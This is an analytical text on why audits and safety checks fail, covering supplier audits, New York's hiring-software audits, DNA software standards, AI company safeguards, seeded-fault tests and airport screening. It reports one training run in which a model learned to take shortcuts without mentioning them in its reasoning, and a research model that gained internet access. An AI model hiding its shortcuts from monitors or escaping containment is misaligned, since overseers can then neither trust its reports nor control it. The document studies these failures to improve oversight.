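Large clothing and electronics brands often require outside audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory does. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied almost 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

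Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when every member was a man. A buyer can change who is on the team without redesigning the whole market. The findings also show that payment isn't the only influence on what auditors report. An auditor may be lenient with a familiar manager without any thought of money, and an untrained auditor may not recognise a violation.

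This study covers far more audits than the Gujarat experiment, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Nobody assigned the factories or the auditors at random, and nobody repeated the audits to check how many violations there were. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time the same auditor returns. Statistical adjustments can account for some of these differences but not all. Still, the result about payment is in the same direction as Gujarat's, and it comes from a different industry and many countries.

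A brand that pays for the audit isn't neutral either. It wants to avoid a scandal, but it also wants cheap clothes delivered on time, and a report full of violations might force it to find another supplier. Having the brand pay instead of the factory probably weakens the conflict of interest without removing it. Gujarat's central fund went further, because neither the plant nor its customers controlled the auditor's fee.

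### What an independent auditor can still miss

When the audited company doesn't choose the auditor, the auditor loses a strong reason to lie, and back-checks make lying riskier. But Hutchinson and colleagues list many audit failures that can happen without anyone lying, such as misjudging a threat or failing to deal with a known one.

An honest auditor may be applying a poor standard. Gujarat's auditors measured certain pollutants at certain points, such as the boiler chimney. If a plant's most dangerous chemical is not one of those pollutants, or escapes through a broken pipe behind the building, an auditor can follow every instruction and miss it. The back-check will also miss it, because it repeats the same measurements in the same places. The auditor may then earn a bonus for accuracy because the two readings agree. Finding this kind of fault requires someone who can question the standard,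 such as an engineer who knows the plant or a neighbour who can smell the chemical.

Advance notice of an audit can also hide a problem from an honest auditor. In both of Gujarat's systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An unannounced back-check might then find much higher pollution and make the auditor look dishonest. Unannounced audits would be fairer to auditors and would make it harder for plants to hide their usual pollution.

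A plant may avoid the audit completely, in which case better auditors can't help. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants submitted no report, and the new system didn't clearly change that. Some of these plants had closed or believed they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit.

Somebody also has to act on a truthful report, or honest auditing may only make the record of pollution more accurate. In March 2025, almost half of the posts at India's state pollution control boards were vacant, according to Mongabay India, and the boards often have to rely on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation. The former head of one board told the outlet that the authorities will still have to act on whatever the auditors find.

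Random assignment also has drawbacks. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in the old market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so a few plants apparently wanted the truth. A lottery with a flat fee removes that reward for good work, so the bonus for accuracy has to replace it. Frequent reassignment also suits a one-day pollution test better than a financial audit, because an auditor may need months to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in such cases. They also warned that over a longer period, back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

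Back-checks work best when two competent people should get nearly the same answer. Pollution varies from day to day, but a laboratory can measure it, and an auditor's average error over many readings is good evidence of how reliable that auditor is. It is much harder to back-check a judgement that a safety case is convincing, or that an AI model is safe enough to release, because two careful reviewers might disagree. A regulator that paid reviewers for agreeing could teach them to guess each other's answers.

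## Audits and safety reviews of AI systems

Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release takes judgement, but some properties of AI systems are easy to measure, such as how many men and how many women a hiring program selects. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require audits of this kind for commercial software. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary of the audit online, and tell candidates about the software.

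### New York's hiring law

The auditor calculates what share of each group the software selects and divides it by the highest group's share. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. New York's law has no such threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

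At first, few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell from this how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other evidence, such as an interviewer's opinion. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

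Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers might consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence of bias. If so, the published audits probably show less bias than the ones employers withheld.

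Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers were disclosing some unfavorable results.

But some of the audits could not have revealed much. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of real applicants' records. In some cases auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which makes every group look about equal no matter how the real software behaves. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

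Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants had not given their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio was 0.53 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could be below 0.8 once the missing applicants were counted. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

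One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. This looks like audit washing, the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it, but the audit was too limited to show whether the software was fair.

The city's own checks were also weak. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints from job applicants, who usually couldn't know whether the law covered an employer's software. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test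 calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits, in effect a back-check on the regulator, and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are genuine, the department caught at most about 6% of the problems. It had a workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring software.

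WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and it advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Tougher enforcement would probably lead to more audits, but they could have the same gaps as the old ones unless the city also changes what an audit must contain.

### Meeting a standard without serving its purpose

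One common remedy for weak audits is a detailed standard for auditors to follow. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines one such standard for software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA.

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the sample with a suspect's DNA and calculates how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to it than if someone else did. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases. Under ASB 018, a standard that a forensic science body published in 2020, these tests are supposed to establish the software's limits, such as how many people's DNA a sample can contain before the results become unreliable. Judges in two federal cases excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratory's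 own tests.

Jin and colleagues found five public reports of such tests, all for the program STRmix, and concluded that each could be read as meeting the standard. But none of the laboratories had used the errors they found to rule out any type of sample.

The standard's wording makes this possible. It calls for laboratories to determine the software's "limitations", but doesn't define the word or require anyone to write the limitations down. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, which they can do without deciding how accurate the software needs to be. Analysts have to tell the program how many people contributed to a sample, and laboratories must also "consider" what happens when that number is wrong. In one New York test, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the program the correct number, which nobody knows for certain in a real case. After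 some false matches, one report stated that they were "not a failure of STRmix". Another claimed that a trained analyst would spot such errors, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts did.

This study is better evidence about the standard than about the laboratories. Three of the five reports are older than the standard, and only one, from the Maryland State Police in 2024, claims to comply with it. Jin and colleagues read every vague requirement in the most lenient way to find the least a laboratory could do and still comply, so a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Probably around 100 such reports exist in the United States, and most are not public. Two of the researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, which gives them inside knowledge but also a professional interest in its faults.

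The Maryland report is the most worrying, because the laboratory did claim compliance. It was one of the two that used the correct number of contributors, but it tested only one four-person sample to see whether repeated runs gave consistent results. In another case, a federal court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results. A judge who does this is relying on the standard to guarantee a quality that its wording doesn't require.

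### Why paperwork can stay the same while harm increases

New York's employers and the crime laboratories mostly use software that someone else built. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) offer a mathematical model of what can go wrong between the seller of an AI system and the organisation that buys it. They use the term "proxy compliance" for cases where the seller meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

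In the model, the seller decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer buys the system if its openness meets a fixed minimum, such as a required set of documents, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The key variable is the cost of switching to another supplier. Evidence of harm is useful to a customer that can demand compensation or leave, but much less useful to one that has built its whole business around the system. The model therefore divides the customer's ability to act on evidence by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. The customer keeps half of this ability when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9.

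A locked-in customer has less reason to monitor the system, so less evidence of harm emerges. Regulators need that evidence to punish the seller, so the seller faces less risk and puts less effort into prevention. But the seller still supplies exactly the minimum required documents, because fewer would lose the sale and more would cost money and make punishment more likely. Burnat and Davidson therefore predict that as switching costs rise, visible compliance will stay the same while outcomes get worse.

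In the paper's example, the system would cause harm 60% of the time if the seller did nothing to prevent it. The chance that evidence comes to light is 1 − e^−(t + m), where t is the system's openness, fixed at 0.2, and m is the amount of monitoring. With high switching costs, m is only 0.03, the chance of evidence is 21%, and harm occurs 37% of the time. With low switching costs, m rises to 0.10, the chance of evidence rises to 26%, and harm falls to 27%. The seller's documents would look the same in both cases. If a strong independent audit is added, the seller prevents all the harm because it can no longer count on the customer's inattention.

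Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and have not tested the model on data. They also assume part of the result, because the customer in the model can see how much effort the seller puts into prevention but decides whether to buy purely on the minimum requirement. The model leaves out that real customers sometimes care about more than that and that real sellers have reputations to protect. It can still be proved wrong, which is in its favour. Its main prediction fails if customers who find it hard to switch suffer no more harm than those who find it easy, after allowing for how risky their systems are.

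For the strong audit in the example, Burnat and Davidson have in mind an auditor who is truly independent of the seller. They warn that an audit can also become proxy compliance, in which case it adds almost nothing to the seller's risk.

### A training penalty that spoiled the evidence

AI developers also rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get a good score without doing the task properly.

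*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning accidentally became misleading. Google was penalising the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

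Judged by its reasoning alone, the model would have seemed greatly improved. Some of that improvement was false, because training had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Something similar seems to have happened with American pilots, who reported far fewer near-collisions once they could be punished for them. This is also close to what Power called colonization, except that the pressure changed the record more than the work. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

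This was one accidental training run, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But it is unusually direct evidence, because Google must have had some way to detect the shortcuts other than reading about them. A developer with no other way to detect them could make the same mistake and believe the training had succeeded.

### Safeguards inside AI companies

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards the company now uses. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety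 cases, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

Reviewing a model before staff use it makes sense, because the internet incident involved a model the public had never used. The halt system is probably the hardest of these safeguards to turn into a ritual, because it is easy to test. But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. People could take much longer to notice a problem and agree to stop, and only a realistic exercise would measure that delay.

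Like Netflix's deliberate failures, the containment tests look for weaknesses in the real system instead of in a description of it. They also have the same limitation, because the models doing the testing might all miss the same weakness. Safety cases and reviews depend more on people. The Nimrod safety case showed that people can sign off a document nobody has read properly. OpenAI's reviews will be more convincing if the company can point to models it held back. It also introduced these measures soon after a serious incident, when a company is most likely to be strict.

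Anthropic has openly withdrawn one of its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become more dangerous if one company paused while less careful ones continued.

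Critics see the dropped commitment as Anthropic giving way to competition. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the dropped commitment as one of their reasons. According to the group's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

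Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals used the time to overtake it. But the same argument would justify dropping almost any expensive safeguard that competitors lack, and it amounts to accepting production pressure as a reason to drop safeguards. A commitment to stop is also most useful when stopping would hurt the company most, so dropping it under competition removes it just when it might have mattered.

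In one respect, the change was better than ritual compliance, because governments and customers could see what Anthropic had removed and object, as with the inspections that the Navy cut. If Anthropic had left the commitment in its policy after deciding not to honour it, they might have kept relying on it. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop on its own for 11 days to deal with a specific fault, but that is much easier than stopping for months while rivals catch up.

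### Bringing in outside auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic largely design their own safeguards and decide when to change them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies and have access to confidential information about their models, computing, security and decisions.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is about the best that audits achieve today, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The methods needed for the top two levels don't exist yet.

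Brundage and colleagues worry that such audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and several parts of their proposal are meant to prevent this. Auditors would choose their own tests and measures instead of just confirming the company's. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, for example after an update to the model. This would fix a weakness of New York's law, under which an employer can rely on an audit for a year. But somebody would have to keep checking the conditions, or companies would go on citing lapsed findings.

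The proposal would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and make auditors disclose their financial ties, but it leaves open who should pay them. It only calls for urgent work on other payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The experiment in Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and could be very useful if it repeated some of the auditors' tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. If it only read the auditors' files, it would add another layer of what Power called "control of control".

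The proposal draws on experience in other industries, and nobody has yet tested whether a higher level of assurance finds more faults in an AI company than a lower one. Some of its contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers could gain work if the proposal were adopted.

### Testing whether people understand their own work

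Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI now writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They fear that staff will approve work they don't understand, much as programmers approve an agent's commands without reading them. Their proposed audit therefore tests the people responsible for the work rather than the work.

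An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. The auditor would then call them at short notice to a meeting that Bodkin and colleagues compare to a thesis defence. For up to about 90 minutes, staff would explain, without help from AI, what they built, why they built it that way and how it could fail. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. For each important part of the work, at least one of them would need to understand it. If nobody understood a part, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem.

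The design includes several protections against superficial audits. Short notice would make it hard to cram, and follow-up questions would make it hard to recite a prepared answer. A team that didn't turn up in time would face the same restrictions as one that failed. Auditors would rotate and pick some of the work at random, and a separate board would watch for signs that they were going easy on anyone. Staff would have less reason to bluff because a failure would not count against them in performance reviews. But a failure could still delay a release, which gives their managers a reason to want a pass.

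Random selection lets Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company needs. If a quarter of audits would end in failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would, the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures count only the failures that auditors recognise. Suppose a quarter of all projects have a serious gap in understanding but auditors miss half the gaps. The chance that 17 audits will reveal a gap falls to about 90%, and if auditors miss nine gaps out of ten, it falls to 35%.

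Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to show that people are paying less attention. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, both in early 2024 and in the most recent quarters. But by June 2026 they wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on these changes as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the figure was 36%. A manager who tracked only whether a review took place would have seen little difference for the changes without signs of AI use.

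The fall in comments may have more to do with volume than with carelessness. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, so a reviewer who wrote as many comments as before would write about 35% as many per line. Either way, each line probably gets less human attention, although reviewers may comment less because the code is cleaner or because automated tools catch the small mistakes first. These projects are public, and work inside the leading companies may differ.

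No company has tried a comprehension audit. Even a perfect one would show only that staff understand their work, and they could still misjudge how dangerous the system is. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that companies might weaken the audits to keep up with rivals, and the change to Anthropic's policy suggests that this concern is realistic. The researchers think that publicity would help prevent this, but that a legal requirement for every company would be the best protection.

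Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of at least 22 audits at one company, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. The results would not be binding. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, with a target of agreeing at least 90% of the time. Meeting that target would show that the grades are consistent, though both auditors could still miss the same gap. They acknowledge that if every team passed, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit could not detect when they didn't.

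## Testing whether a safeguard still catches anything

When a check finds nothing, it is unclear whether there were no problems or the check missed them. The same doubt arises when every team passes a comprehension audit, and it lasts longer than most managers would expect.

In a hypothetical factory, two reviewers check engineering drawings before production, and one drawing in 200 (0.5%) has a serious fault. One reviewer reads carefully and catches 80% of the faults, while the other has slipped into ritual compliance and catches 10%. The careful reviewer therefore has a 0.4% chance of finding a fault in any given drawing, and the ritual reviewer has a 0.05% chance. Over 100 drawings, the chance of finding nothing is about 67% for the careful reviewer (0.996 to the power of 100) and about 95% for the ritual one. Most likely, both will report a clean batch. If a manager initially thought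 a reviewer was equally likely to be either kind, a clean batch should raise the estimated chance that the reviewer is the ritual one from 50% to only 59%, which is too weak a basis for action.

Over 1,000 drawings, the careful reviewer has about a 2% chance of finding nothing and the careless one about 61%, so a clean record suggests carelessness. But this inference works only because the example gives the fault rate. If one drawing in 2,000 had a fault, the careful reviewer would have a 67% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 drawings. Managers seldom know the fault rate, because they would normally learn it from the review.

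The manager could instead slip in 20 seeded faults, which are harmless faults planted to test whether a safeguard catches them. The careful reviewer would catch about 16 and the ritual reviewer about two. Chance would rarely make the two hard to tell apart, since the careful reviewer would catch fewer than ten faults in fewer than one in every 1,000 tests. But 20 faults are too few to reveal a slight decline. A reviewer who catches 16 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take well over 100 seeded faults.

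All of this assumes that faults turn up independently, that each reviewer's detection rate stays the same, and that nobody raises false alarms, which a real test would have to count. The seeded faults must also be as hard to find as real ones and look no different to the reviewer, and both conditions are difficult to meet.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Bombs almost never reach an airport checkpoint, so the staff who X-ray baggage could lose the ability to spot one without anybody noticing. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the fake item removed; otherwise, staff search the bag.

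In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who did better on the fakes also did better on the covert tests, and their odds of passing one were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in their score on the fakes.

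The scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they overestimate what a screener would catch. The screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, and a larger share of the fakes. One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. A screener can score well on such images by looking for bad editing.

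Mixing in known targets helped in laboratory searches, and fake weapons might keep screeners alert in the same way. The airport's screeners caught more of the fakes over the years, but this can't confirm the effect because no group worked without fakes for comparison. Experience, training or better recruitment could also explain the rise, as could familiarity with the images, since the airport was sure to replace only about a tenth of them each year.

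The rising scores also made the test less informative, because when almost all screeners catch almost all the fakes, the remaining differences between them are mostly luck. In the first six months, screeners each had to see 93 fakes before their scores were reliable enough for a rough comparison (a reliability of 0.7, meaning that chance accounts for 30% of the variation). In the last six months, they had to see 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

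### Planted errors in documents

Litvak (2026) used the same method in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* to test AI systems that review scientific papers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93 because they tended to miss different errors, which is an argument for using more than one reviewer. But the seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

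That pattern is more useful than the totals, because a reviewer who catches every wrong number may still overlook a hazard that the document never mentions, and an organisation that plants only wrong numbers will never find out. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and it is unclear how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

The difficulty of the planted errors matters too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that most systems caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. On machine-learning papers, the two best systems caught 84% of one broad class of errors, while two other reviewers built specifically for that field caught less than 3% of all the planted errors. Someone who knew only that a specialised tool had reviewed every paper would have had no reason to suspect that it missed so much.

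Seeded faults can also show that a different kind of check would work better. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a conventional program and two AI judges received the same evidence about research claims containing 553 seeded faults. The program caught all 553, while the judges caught 342 and 319. Such a program can only test what someone has stated exactly, but where an exact statement is possible, an organisation has little reason to rely on a reader to notice faults.

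### Smuggling as a test

Inserting a picture tests one person looking at one screen. A covert test sends someone through the whole checkpoint with a mock weapon, so it also tests the metal detector, the pat-down and the bag search.

In 2015, undercover investigators working for the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. One investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The investigators had no special training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had a clean record by the measure most people care about, and still does, since nobody has repeated the attacks of September 2001. But in Rahmanan (2026), *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*,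 the security expert Bruce Schneier gives most of the credit to stronger cockpit doors and to passengers who now know to fight back.

The aviation professor Jeffrey Price disagrees, arguing that screening deters attackers. He points out that hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, the year that universal screening began. Even a checkpoint with a very low detection rate might deter people who don't know the rate. Covert tests can't measure this deterrence, but it would be unwise to rely on it after the news has reported the test results.

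Another round of tests in 2017 found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, according to the unclassified summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017). The detailed results are secret, but Fortune (2017) cited an ABC News source who put the failure rate at around 80%. That is lower than in 2015, but outsiders can't tell whether screening improved, because they don't know whether the two rounds were equally difficult. At the European airport, the odds of catching an item in the hardest category of covert test were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. The 79% success rate there and the 4% success rate in America therefore don't show that European screeners are 20 times better. Price also warns against judging today's checkpoints by old results, because the technology and procedures have changed since.

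Besides these outside investigations, the TSA tests itself. Local staff run some of the tests, and a team from headquarters runs the same scenarios at many of the airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, screeners did consistently better when local staff ran the test, and the gap was larger than the TSA's own limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the two sets agreed well enough. This difference would make sense if checkpoint screeners were recognising the local testers, since the people who screen checked baggage don't normally meet its owner.

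Local tests were easy to recognise. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests normally stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched but failed many of the tests run by headquarters. The TSA still used the local results in its quarterly performance reports to the White House budget office. It had known about the problem for years and was planning new measures.

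Sometimes the warning is more deliberate. Defense Daily reports that when the inspector general tested access controls at several airports in 2006, TSA officials sent field staff details of the testing methods and a description of one of the testers.

### When the inspectors are in the building

Surprise is also hard to maintain during a long inspection. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months, but they stay for days and everyone knows they are there. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena used this in a 2017 study that compared elderly and disabled patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

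Of patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted in inspection weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death for every 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). Both intervals come close to zero, but the fall probably wasn't due to chance, because it was larger than 99.5% of those the researchers got by shuffling the inspection dates at random 1,000 times.

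An inspection week is at most about one week in 78. If the result is right, then in almost every other week hospitals deliver slightly worse care than their staff show they can deliver when inspectors are there. But the difference is small and most patients do equally well in either kind of week, so the result doesn't imply that the hospitals' safeguards are rituals in ordinary weeks.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently during inspections. Hospital-acquired infections didn't become rarer, nor did most of the other problems that inspectors concentrate on. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers think being watched made clinicians more attentive in general. Jena, who describes an inspection as "an enormous fire drill", had thought the disruption might even harm patients. If general attentiveness is the explanation, a hospital couldn't reproduce the benefit by adding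 the inspectors' items to a checklist, and it couldn't expect people to stay that attentive all year.

Payroll records from American nursing homes give a clearer view of what changes during an inspection, because they show who was at work each day. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that on the peak day of an annual inspection, nurses at a typical home worked about ten more hours in total than usual, and nurse assistants about seven more. Admissions fell by 9%. Homes also sent more residents to hospital who returned within two weeks, leaving fewer for the inspectors to see. Nearly all of these changes stopped when the inspection ended, and staffing was back to normal the next day. The inspections are supposed to be unannounced, though there are stories of homes learning the dates.

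The inspection ratings still predicted survival. Chen and Dillender used how far patients lived from highly and poorly rated homes to account for the possibility that sicker patients may choose differently. Patients who went to a highly rated home were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days, a reduction of about 5%. Ratings predicted survival better among homes that made less effort for the inspectors. As with the scores for fake weapons, a test that gives inflated results can still rank its subjects in roughly the right order. This helps a family choosing a home, but is much less useful to a regulator who needs to know whether a home is safe on an ordinary day.

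### Cheaper signs of a working check

Planting deliberate faults and hiring people to try to smuggle things past a check take money and planning, so most organisations look for easier signs that a safeguard is working. Several of these signs are useful as long as nobody turns them into targets to be met.

One test is how often a check stops or changes the work. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each time a person overrules an AI system's decision, and why. A log with no entries after thousands of decisions deserves a closer look. But in the example of the drawings, even the careful reviewer would stop only about four in every 1,000, so a low count proves little. If a manager then expects a certain number of rejections, the reviewer can reach it by sending drawings back over spelling mistakes. It is safer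 to ask what would have happened if the factory had built from a few of the rejected drawings.

A very short review time is more informative than a long one. A reviewer who approves 60 long reports in an hour can't have read them, but one who is required to spend at least ten minutes on each file can open it and do something else. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts that might contain one wrong figure. It caught a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, although 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups. People may behave differently, but the result suggests that a good reputation can weaken a check, because a reviewer who expects clean work looks less hard for mistakes.

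Managers can also look at whether anyone fixes the problems a check finds. By September 2018, the TSA's headquarters inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses to the agency's process for resolving them. The agency had closed one, because an office had changed its policy, but had closed none through the repairs that the process was meant to organise. Three had waited four to seven months for someone to take charge of them. Earlier, TSA headquarters neither required airport directors to act on recommendations from covert tests nor tracked whether they did, which led Zenko to call such testing "pointless".

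A count of closed findings is a poor measure unless somebody repeats the original test, because it is easy to announce that a finding is closed. After a later round of covert tests, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, told Congress under oath that the department had carried out all the inspector general's recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The recommendations officially remained "open and unresolved". The department had classified a key finding so highly that only 13 people could see it, none of them TSA leaders, who would have had to fix the problem. The TSA's inspectors do sometimes run another covert test after the agency has closed a weakness.

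The last of these signs is whether people can explain what they approved. A manager could pick one of yesterday's approvals and ask the person who signed it what it was for, what could have gone wrong and what they looked at. Somebody who approved it by reflex will struggle. But staff who expect the question will prepare an answer, and a team may start keeping notes for the interview instead of thinking about the risk. The short notice and follow-up questions of a comprehension audit should make it harder to prepare. Still, someone can understand a design thoroughly without having checked the final version, and nobody knows yet how well a good explanation predicts that a person would have caught a fault.

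Some of these signs may also appear late, as waivers did in the NASA simulation. A backlog of unresolved findings, for example, probably builds up only after people have been ignoring the check for some time. An organisation that can run only one test should therefore plant a small set of well-hidden faults, using the signs that are easier to collect to decide where to put them.

### What testing costs

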